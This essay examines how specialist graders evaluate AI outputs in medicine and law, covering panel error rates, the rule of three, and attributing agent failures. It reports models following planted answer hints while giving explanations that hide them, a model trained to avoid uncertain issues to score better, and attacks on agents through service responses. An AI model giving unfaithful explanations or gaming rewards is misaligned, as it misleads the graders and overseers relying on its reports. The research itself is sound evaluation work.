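Many professional claims are easier to check than to produce. A lawyer can look up a citation without being able to write the brief, and a physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once that it fits all the test results. Checking also takes less time. GDPval's graders needed little more than an hour to compare work that took a professional about seven hours.

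A grader can reject an answer as soon as she finds one serious error, but to approve it she has to be satisfied that there are no errors, including omissions. To notice that the warfarin answer leaves out the interaction, she has to go through the woman's medicines herself, which is most of the work of answering the question. Checking may even be harder than answering afresh, because reading the draft has already given her the impression that nothing is wrong.

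If physicians could easily recognise good answers, giving them a strong model should make them at least as accurate as the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 50 physicians. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, each had an hour for up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

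The physicians with the model gained only two of a possible 16 points. Either they didn't recognise good advice when they saw it, or their prompts didn't produce it. Only the first explanation would count against the idea that checking is easy, and we can't tell from the scores which is right. Physicians in this trial seem to have trusted the model too little, whereas those in Qazi and colleagues' trial seem to have trusted it too much. Both results make sense if physicians have difficulty telling good advice from bad, and so follow or ignore it for other reasons.

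HLE is a useful test because its questions are meant to have unambiguous, easily verified answers. Experts still disputed roughly one in six of those answers, and settling a dispute could depend on one person remembering an old paper.

Checking therefore seems to be easier when an answer points to evidence that the grader can obtain and understand, such as a citation, a calculation or a test result, than when she has to work out what is missing or judge whether a whole course of treatment was wise. Developers can make some of these harder tasks easier. For example, they could require the chatbot to list every medicine it considered, so that the grader can compare the list with the patient's record. A physician can also write down the two or three things a safe answer must contain before she reads the chatbot's answer. This takes longer, but it prevents the chatbot's answer from influencing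 her list.

### How much extra graders help

Using three specialists instead of one helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose each misses 30% of the dangerous answers. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of those answers (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they have the same gaps in their knowledge, for example because none of them learned that warfarin interacts with certain antibiotics, the figure can be as high as 30%.

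Most panels probably fall in between. If all three graders miss the same 20% of the dangerous answers and miss the others independently, a grader who misses 30% overall must miss 12.5% of the others, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30. No grader then catches 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³, or 20.2%, of the dangerous answers.

| How the three graders' misses are related | Dangerous answers passed if one flag is enough to fail an answer | Dangerous answers passed by majority vote |
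|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 20% of errors in a shared blind spot | 20.2% | 23.4% |
| Complete overlap | 30% | 30% |

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of graders. A majority vote loses most of the benefit of adding graders, even when they miss errors independently. Failing an answer after a single flag catches far more errors, but it also fails more good answers. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, three independent graders will together flag about 14%. In HLE's review of health-related questions, the share in dispute fell from 25% to 18% when a single objection was no longer enough to count a question as disputed. A single flag should therefore lead to a second review.

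Biro and colleagues' results suggest that a small panel might catch errors that a single physician would miss. Five of the 20 physicians noticed the danger to the child with ketoacidosis. If three of the 20 were picked at random, there would be a 40% chance that all three had missed it. With five, the chance would fall to about 19%. Including a paediatrician or a diabetes nurse might reduce it further, because people with different training are less likely to overlook the same things. A pharmacist may be the best second grader for the warfarin answer.

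## What does judging the outcome leave out?

Even a panel of physicians and pharmacists that caught every bad answer it read would have seen only finished answers. Most of the grading described so far is *outcome-based judgement*, which means grading a finished output without examining how the system produced it. *Process-based judgement* means grading the steps or reasoning that led to the output.

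### Two chatbots, one answer

Two chatbots could both correctly tell the woman on warfarin not to take the antibiotic yet, because the two drugs together can cause bleeding, and to call her doctor. The first looks up all her medicines in a database of drug interactions. The second has no database but learned from its training text that a bleeding warning usually follows the words "warfarin" and "antibiotic". A physician would be right to give both answers the top score.

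The next patient has been prescribed the same antibiotic but also takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug. This combination can dangerously suppress the bone marrow. The first chatbot finds the combination in its database and warns her, while the second has no information about it and tells her to drink plenty of water.

The argument has three steps:

1. Different processes can produce the same output.
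2. A grader who sees only the output has to give it the same grade whichever process produced it.
3. The processes may produce different outputs in the next case.

The grader therefore can't tell from this output which process produced it, and so can't predict what the system will do when those processes would lead to different outputs. Philosophers say the output *underdetermines* the process.

The grade may still be correct, since both warfarin answers were safe. Experts can also learn something about the process from outputs. A single question about methotrexate would have distinguished the two chatbots, and a wide range of test questions rules out many possible processes, though never all of them.

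For some purposes, it doesn't matter how a chatbot produces its answers. If physicians grade 1,000 randomly chosen answers and pass 990, about 99% of the chatbot's other answers should pass too, as long as the questions stay similar and nobody changes the system.

An accurate system can become inaccurate when circumstances change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear, the program treats their zip code as a sign of serious disease and diagnoses them correctly. Five years after the factory closes, the extra risk has gone, but the program still uses the zip code in the same way, and patients may have surgery they don't need. A doctor who had checked only the earlier diagnoses would have found them correct and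 had no warning of the later errors.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for faulty reasoning behind correct diagnoses. They gave 207 picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference materials. The researchers also told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, each under its own heading. A physician from the relevant specialty then checked each part.

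The physician found a flaw in at least one part of GPT-4V's response to 35.5% (about 60) of the questions it got right. Mistakes about the image were the most common. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

A flaw in the model's explanation doesn't always mean that the model was right by luck. Physicians could mark a part "partially correct" for a minor omission, and only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. But the physicians may also have missed some flaws, since across the nine specialties, those who did better on the quiz tended to find more of them.

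A model can also answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, a 2024 study, found that GPT-4V could answer 76 of 98 clinical questions from the text alone, and that adding the images didn't help. Newer models seem to get more from images but still rely heavily on text. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (2026) cites a test of six models on 56 neuroradiology cases, in which accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 76.8% with text and images, and from 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone. A radiologist who saw only a correct diagnosis couldn't tell whether the model had read the scan or inferred the disease from the patient's history. A model that relied on the history could misdiagnose a patient whose history pointed to the wrong disease.

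Text-only questions raise a similar doubt. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". All the models they tested became substantially less accurate, which suggests that the models had partly been recognising familiar answers. But the new questions were probably harder for anyone, because ruling out every other option takes more knowledge than recognising the right one.

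### Failures too rare to appear

Graders can't find a failure that isn't in their sample. Suppose physicians grade 300 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous ones. If *p* is the true share of dangerous answers, the chance of finding none among *n* answers is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To see how high *p* could plausibly be, set this chance to 5% and solve:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
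- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 300 answers it gives 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be about 1%, or 10,000 dangerous answers in a million.

| Answers graded, none dangerous | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous answers per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
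| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One physician would need 2,000 hours to grade the answers in the last row at about four minutes each, the pace of the physicians who graded whole answers for Bologna and colleagues.

The formula should use the number of different answers, not the number of grades. Afolabi and colleagues had physicians flag invented facts in replies to patients, and ChatGPT's replies received no flags in 150 ratings. Those ratings came from five physicians who all read the same 30 replies, so the upper limit is about 10%, rather than the 2% that entering 150 would give.

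The rule also assumes that graders notice every dangerous answer. If they miss two-thirds, as the physicians in the inbox study did, the limit for 300 answers rises from 1% to 3%.

Even a perfect grader learns little about rare kinds of question. If one question in 1,000 is about taking an antibiotic with warfarin, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none (0.999³⁰⁰). Organisers can instead have physicians grade 300 answers about drug interactions, and finding no errors would put the failure rate for that subject at no more than about 1%. But they have to suspect in advance that interactions are a weak point. They would have good reason to suspect this if they knew that the chatbot had no interaction database.

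### Results that arrive late or never

Specialists who grade medical or legal advice are usually predicting what would happen if someone followed it, and they seldom find out whether they were right. A psychiatrist who grades a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user typically reads an anonymous transcript and can't ask how the user was a month later. A litigator whose client takes advice to settle never learns how the trial would have gone.

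Acting on the advice can also make it impossible to check. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. If a baby receives antibiotics and stays well, nobody can tell whether the prediction was correct.

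Overtreatment is hard to spot for the same reason. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal overtreatment, because they show how similar patients do without the operation.

When graders do learn what happened, it can distort how they judge the advice. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* in five experiments with undergraduates, published in 1988. In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as worse if they read that the man had died than if they read that he had survived, although the physician had known the same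 facts in both versions. Participants who were asked about it felt that the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings.

Most women who took the antibiotic with warfarin would probably not have a serious bleed. A physician who knows this woman came to no harm may therefore grade the chatbot's answer too leniently, and one who knows she bled may grade it too harshly. Organisers can avoid this by collecting grades before they reveal the result. They shouldn't ignore results altogether, because bleeding rates among thousands of patients are excellent evidence about the advice, even though one patient's result is weak evidence.

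A related bias may have affected the physicians in Jin and colleagues' study. They could see the official answers when they checked GPT-4V's explanations, so they may have been more forgiving of the reasoning behind correct diagnoses. If so, 35.5% underestimates how often that reasoning was flawed.

### Does the stated reasoning drive the answer?

An organiser who worries about hidden flaws can ask the system to explain its answer and have specialists grade the explanation. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful* if it reflects how the system actually reached its answer. This method would reveal the system's process only if the explanation is faithful.

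A language model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful because the model writes it the same way it writes any other text. Having learned from many human explanations, the model can produce a reasonable-sounding one for almost any answer, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the calculations behind the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it. Writing out intermediate steps first can influence the answer and does help models with complex tasks, but the answer may also depend on something those steps leave out.

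Afolabi and colleagues tested this with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They couldn't see inside ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they changed the questions and watched how the answers changed. In the most revealing test, they added a correct or incorrect hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is option B".

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
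| Correct answers with no hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct answers with a true hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Correct answers with a false hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Explanations that mentioned the false hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The hint was the only change to the question, so it must have caused most of the new answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini gave only medical reasons for those answers. Claude mentioned the false hint about half the time, but it followed the hint just as often in answers that didn't mention it. The researchers used a program that searched for set phrases to find mentions, so they could have missed a few indirect ones.

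True hints are even more troubling for graders, because none of the models mentioned them. A physician would have read an almost perfect set of answers with medical explanations, and no sign that someone had supplied the answers. Few patients write "the correct answer is option B", but a patient might well say that her pharmacist has already approved the antibiotic.

A subtler cue rarely misled the models. The researchers showed them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B no more than 2% of the time, although earlier research had found older models vulnerable to such patterns.

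In a third test, each model listed up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the part of the question that supported each one. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only 10–12% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers took as evidence that the answers often didn't depend on the stated reasons.

This evidence is much weaker, because exam questions often contain overlapping clues. One question described a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together indicate a rare inherited disease. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections, so a good doctor wouldn't have changed the diagnosis either.

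All three models became less accurate on average when a clue they had cited was deleted, by 2 to 8 percentage points, so those clues did have some influence. Afolabi and colleagues say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they are comparing percentages of groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT, 31% of deletions corrected the answer in the 8 questions it had originally got wrong, and 5% spoiled the answer in the 92 it had got right, which is equivalent to gaining about 2.5 questions and losing 4.6.

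### Grading the reasoning

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians scored each reply from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople scored how useful, clear and trustworthy it seemed.

| Average score out of 5 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
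|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians noticed differences in accuracy, while the laypeople trusted all three models about equally. The physicians also found the models almost equally logical, so a coherent argument was a poor indicator of medical accuracy. The paper describes the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but physicians can't judge faithfulness from a short reply, because they would have to know what else had influenced the model.

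Agreement within each group was also low. The reliability of the average score was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten laypeople. The estimated reliability of a single rater, using the Spearman–Brown formula, is about 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a layperson.

Lawyers agreed much more when they had a detailed key. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how Korean courts had decided real cases. The researchers extracted a tree of issues from each judgment. In one case, a family sued an insurer after a death, and the main issue was whether the insurer had to pay. That depended on whether the death was an accident under the policy, which in turn depended on whether it was sudden, unexpected and due to an external cause, such as choking, rather than an existing illness. Two models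 might both predict that the family would lose, but only one might have considered the cause of death.

Seven lawyers, in two groups that didn't communicate, graded 44 responses covering 300 issues. For each issue, they marked whether the response addressed it and whether it reached the same conclusion as the court. The groups' agreement (alpha) was 0.87. The work took about 13 hours in total, a little over a minute per issue for each group, so this kind of grading can be quick once an answer key exists.

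The lawyers were comparing a response with a court's recorded conclusions, which is easier than deciding whether an argument is sound, so the high alpha doesn't mean that lawyers agree this well about legal reasoning in general. Half of the ten points in each score also depended on whether the model had predicted the court's final order, so agreement on the order alone would have brought the groups' scores much closer together.

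Marking the issues shows where an argument went wrong. OpenAI's o3 considered the cause of death in the insurance case, but a paramedic's report misled it into blaming choking. A smaller model never broke the question into the three conditions. A lawyer who checked only the final prediction couldn't have told these mistakes apart.

Grades for reasoning can also improve training. Lee and colleagues trained a small model once with rewards based on the whole score and once with rewards only for predicting the final order. Its average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77 with whole-score rewards and to 4.31 with final-order rewards. Whole-score rewards also produced more correct final orders, even though the other method rewarded only those. But the researchers ran each method only once, and the model trained on the whole score raised fewer of the relevant issues than before training. It seems to have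 learned to avoid uncertain issues that might lose it points.

The lawyers were still grading a text. A model could base its prediction on the fact that insurers usually win such cases, then write a careful discussion of all the issues and earn full marks. Process-based grading is worth using because it gives a specialist more places to find a mistake, but it can't establish that the written argument produced the answer.

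### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors have often used treatments successfully without knowing how they work. The philosopher Alex John London points out that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation. Choosing an understandable system over a more accurate one could lead to deaths.

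He also doubts that human experts meet the standard critics set for machines. Doctors constantly adjust treatments for patients unlike those in the trials, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones.

London discusses a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics used the example to argue that doctors must be able to see inside such programs, since a hospital might otherwise trust the rating and send these patients home, which would be disastrous. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, such as who needs intensive care, without testing it for that purpose.

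This is a strong argument for judging systems by results, but it gives less support to grading outputs. A physician's grade for the warfarin answer is only an opinion about what would happen. Doctors trusted aspirin because it relieved patients' pain, not because other doctors approved of the prescription. London wants trials that compare an AI system with normal care and measure what happens to patients, followed by regular checks after hospitals adopt it.

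Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many AI systems change as they receive new data. A trial of last year's version may therefore reveal little about this year's.

Clinicians disagree about what they need to know before accepting an AI system. In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a set of interviews about AI and rare diseases, one person said a good randomised trial would be enough, as it would be for a new heart drug, while others wanted to know how the algorithms worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. If doctors ignore the more accurate system for this reason, it can't help their patients.

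Durán and Jongsma defend opaque systems with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Formanek had developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People are justified in believing a sum, for example, if they worked it out by a method that normally gives correct results. Durán and Jongsma argue that medical staff can likewise be justified in trusting a program's chemotherapy dose if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

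They propose four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation* compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- A *history of implementations* shows which methods have worked or failed before.
- *Expert knowledge* includes specialists' evaluations of the system.

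Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. Developers often use a second program to show which features influenced the first, such as the size and colour of a mole. But the second program may be just as opaque, so users need a reason to trust it as well. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand what a system does and make more accurate decisions with it. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat explanations as proof, but people can still use them as evidence and test them.

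Critics questioned whether reliability can be established once and for all, a doubt the factory example illustrates. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that they never meant their list to be fixed, and that different kinds of evidence justify different degrees of trust. They think physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand what data went into it and how good they are, though they don't expect physicians to become programmers.

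They also distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. A doctor may be justified in believing the sepsis prediction and still have to decide whether the risk of infection outweighs the side effects of antibiotics.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) goes further and says that reliability is more than a good track record. His example is a 2016 program that its developers, Wu and Zhang, claimed could recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, some of people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. When the developers shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to roughly chance.

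The shuffling test suggests that the program had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it doesn't show what the difference was. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, however high the score. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the program took no account of either. He thinks a reliable system must also fit with established knowledge and withstand scrutiny by other researchers. He includes physicians among the people whose expertise counts here, even if they know little about how the system works inside.

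Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Some of the mismatches may have been the doctors' mistakes, but the hospitals couldn't rely on the American results alone. Similarly, if American physicians have graded a chatbot's answers about warfarin highly, a hospital with different drugs and guidelines would still need new grades, and preferably a trial, before relying on the chatbot.

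## Can a specialist tell why the system failed?

A physician can be certain that the warfarin answer is dangerous and still not know what to fix, because many different processes could have produced it. "Why did it fail?" is also several questions, and answering one well may not answer the others.

| What "why" asks | A possible answer in the warfarin case | Evidence needed | Does a specialist normally have it? |
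|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong in the field's own terms? | It overlooks an interaction that can cause bleeding | The answer, the patient's details and a knowledge of medicine | Yes |
| Which step first went wrong? | The search returned a leaflet on infections and nothing on warfarin | A log of every step, and reruns with a step corrected | Rarely |
| Which component was responsible? | The search program | The log, the system's design, and reruns with that component changed | No |
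| What in training produced the tendency? | Graders rewarded short, reassuring answers | The training data and feedback, and ideally a second model trained without them | No, and most engineers don't either |

A step happens in only one conversation, while a component, such as the search program, is used in all of them. If the search program failed because a drug name was misspelt, correcting that step helps the current patient, but the program has to be repaired to protect later patients from the same failure.

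Developers need to know which component failed because each kind of fault needs a different repair. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for food delivery in which a separate language model examines every confirmed failure and attributes it to the service model, its written procedures, its tools or the surrounding software. Only the service model's own mistakes are used to train it further, and staff repair the other faults. Training the model on failures caused by a broken tool could teach it to work around the tool. Over five rounds, the whole procedure reduced the rate of bad cases from 6.42% to 1.97%, but this doesn't show how often it identified the right component.

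Explanations that trace a failure to the model's training are the hardest to test. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compares the errors of clinicians and language models, suggests that a model trained on medical text may learn the same mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. That's plausible, but testing it directly would require training another model on different text, which few organisations can afford.

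### Five causes of one omission

Suppose the chatbot receives the woman's medicines from her health record, searches a library of drug information, and follows instructions that its developer wrote. At least five different faults could lead it to tell her that the antibiotic is fine and that she should finish the course and drink plenty of water:

- *A truncated drug list.* The record software passes on only the first ten medicines in alphabetical order, and warfarin is the eleventh. The answer is reasonable for the patient the model was told about.
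- *A failed document search.* The search finds a page on urinary infections but misses the one on interactions.
- *An instruction to be brief.* The developer has asked for answers under 40 words, and the model leaves out the warning to save space.
- *Missing knowledge.* The model learned too little about this pair of drugs to connect them.
- *Chance.* The model gives the warning four times out of five, and this was the fifth.

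The physician can't tell these five cases apart by rereading the answer, because its wording could be the same in all of them. Someone has to look at the input, or change something and run the system again.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated drug list | Inspect the text the model received | Warfarin is missing, and adding it brings the warning back |
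| Failed document search | Inspect the search results, then supply the right page and rerun | The page was missing, and the warning appears when the model has it |
| Instruction to be brief | Change the instruction and rerun | The warning appears much more often |
| Missing knowledge | Ask the model directly, without documents, whether the drugs interact | It repeatedly says no |
| Chance | Rerun with nothing changed | Some answers include the warning and others don't |

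It makes sense to start with the unchanged reruns, because every other test needs them for comparison. Suppose 4 of 20 unchanged reruns include the warning. If an engineer then removes the instruction to be brief and gets the warning in 17 of 20, the instruction clearly mattered. She would learn very little from seeing the warning in a single rerun, because there was a 20% chance of seeing it even with the instruction in place.

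Some of the tests also give the same result for different causes. Supplying the right page would correct the answer if the search had failed, but also if the model had never learned about the interaction. Asking about the interaction directly helps to separate these two causes, but the question gives a hint by naming both drugs. A model may connect them then and still fail to when it has to pick warfarin out of a long list.

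Faults can also combine. If the list omits warfarin and the developer has told the model not to give safety warnings, correcting only one of these faults does not fix the failure. An engineer who made one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

A physician with only the chat window can run rough versions of some of these tests. She can ask again in a new conversation, mention warfarin herself, or paste in a page from a drug reference. If the warning appears once she mentions warfarin, she has narrowed down the causes but can't tell whether the drug was missing from the list or the model overlooked it. She also needs to know that rerunning is worthwhile and that small changes to the input can matter. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a study in which models' accuracy changed when researchers put the same clinical facts in a different order. A doctor has little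 reason to expect this, since two summaries with the same facts describe the same patient.

### The root cause as a counterfactual

Engineers have studied this problem most closely in *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching, calculating and filling in forms. They call the search for the responsible step *failure attribution*. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the root cause of a failed run as the earliest step whose correction can rescue the final result. To test whether step *k* qualifies, an investigator does the following:

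1. Keep steps 1 to *k* − 1 exactly as they were.
2. Replace step *k* with a corrected version.
3. Let the system produce all the later steps again.
4. Check whether the final result is now right.

The root cause is the smallest *k* for which some correction succeeds. This definition is *counterfactual*, meaning it concerns what would have happened if something had been different. A record contains only what did happen, so a reader has to imagine what would have happened after a correction.

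An airline booking in Qi, Yin and colleagues' *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) shows that the visible failure can be misleading. A passenger with $200 to spend wanted to upgrade to business class. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408, so he asked about upgrading only the outbound one, and the agent offered this for $152. The airline's rules require the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The payment failed, and the agent tried other gift cards and payment methods before transferring him to a human. Anyone who read only the end of the conversation would blame the payment system, but the annotators identified the agent's offer as the cause of the failure. The agent had earlier left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations, but correcting that mistake would not have made the offer valid.

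Harmless mistakes like the missing fee are common. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.62 per run, but only one per run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A person who picked a real error at random would pick the critical one about 13% of the time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no one can tell by reading alone whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They point to an earlier study that listed poor checking as a kind of failure, although poor checking was also frequent in successful runs. They also analysed a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled used that route. After they adjusted for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.15,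 with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so they can't tell from the data whether the route made any difference.

A physician who reviews only a chatbot's bad answers can misjudge why it fails. If 85% of its dangerous answers concern patients over 70, she may suspect that it handles older patients badly. To check, she needs to know what percentage of its good answers also concern patients over 70.

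Reruns can also uncover causes that no reader would suspect. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers relabelled a false claim from a model's own reasoning as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory, without changing its wording. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

### Where the definition runs into trouble

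A rerun has to reproduce the original conditions, which is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 agent runs partway through and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final results matched even when the runs differed, so someone who checked only the results would have missed the problem.

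Companies that run models on their own servers may not let outsiders reproduce a run exactly. In that case, investigators can rerun the system many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

The root-cause definition requires only that a correction can succeed, so one lucky rerun could satisfy it. If the chatbot gives the warfarin warning 20% of the time by chance, five useless corrections have a 67% chance of producing at least one warning (1 − 0.8⁵). The comparison with unchanged reruns guards against this.

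Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an early step goes wrong and a later component that is supposed to catch such errors misses it, the later component is to blame. Suppose the warfarin search fails and a separate safety checker then approves the answer. Under the earliest-correction rule, the search is at fault, but under the rule of Chen and colleagues, the checker is. A hospital would presumably want both repaired, but it should be wary of anyone who names a single root cause without saying which rule they used.

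### Technical annotators find it hard too

Even people who have experience with these systems and full records of a failure often disagree about its cause. When Chen and colleagues had expert annotators label failed runs independently, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. The annotators then settled uncertain cases together.

Qi and colleagues had three trained annotators label each run. Their agreement on the critical step, measured by a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on programming tasks, which averaged about 120 steps. The programming figure overstates their agreement because it excludes 24 of the 110 programming runs, in which no two annotators chose the same step. The annotators agreed less on the kind of error, that is, whether it contradicted the task, the earlier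 record or the step itself. Kappa for this was 0.41 for customer service and 0.38 for programming.

Some studies report higher agreement between annotators, but help from language models may have raised it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of programming agents, two annotators reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which can lead two people to the same mistake. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* also saw suggestions from three models, although none consistently matched the final labels.

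Language models don't agree reliably on the cause either. For *ReCast* (2026), three strong models each picked a root cause for each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, about half, and the researchers had to review 384 by hand.

A specialist usually has much less to work with than these annotators. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from an older benchmark that recorded only what the agents had written, and judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of them. They then gave an automated method different amounts of information about their own collection of 220 failures:

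| What the method could use | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Access to the inputs and the system's design made much more difference than reruns did. Reruns may still be important, because their value depends on which steps are chosen for testing, and this method started with the steps that had looked suspect in the record.

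Newer methods do better. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 52.7% of the older benchmark's failures and in 80.3% of 300 failures from its successor. Researchers built the successor by planting one error in each run, so they knew the right answer, but a planted error may be easier to find than a natural one. But on the long programming runs, the best method Qi and colleagues tested found the critical step only 24% of the time. Their annotators worked from the record without rerunning anything, so a method that found the true cause by experiment could have been marked wrong.

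### People without AI training

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of how non-experts reason about chatbots. The researchers gave people without AI expertise a tool for designing a chatbot by writing its instructions. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing systematically. They drew general conclusions from a single success or failure and expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would.

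The models in that study are long out of date, and current ones follow instructions far better. But chatbots still vary from one run to the next, so a single failure remains weak evidence. People are also still tempted to treat chatbots as people. A physician who asks a junior colleague why she didn't mention warfarin will probably learn something, but a chatbot asked the same question will give a fluent explanation that may leave out the real cause of the omission.

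Later studies found similar difficulties with agents. In *ReUseIt* (2025), six people who used language models every day watched recordings of agents failing at tasks on websites. All six could find problems, but explaining them was harder when the goal was subjective, when a fault in the website hid the cause, or when the agent did something unexpected. Three described themselves as expert at writing prompts, so newcomers might do worse. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used agents tried two. Many didn't know what the agents could do or how much detail to give, and felt that everything depended on their first prompt. People who believe this may blame their own wording when the tool is at fault.

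None of these participants were judging work in their own profession. There seems to be no published experiment in which practising physicians or lawyers named the component that caused an error and researchers then checked their answers by rerunning the system. The case for doubting specialists' diagnoses therefore rests on what specialists can't see of the system and on studies of people judging work outside their own profession.

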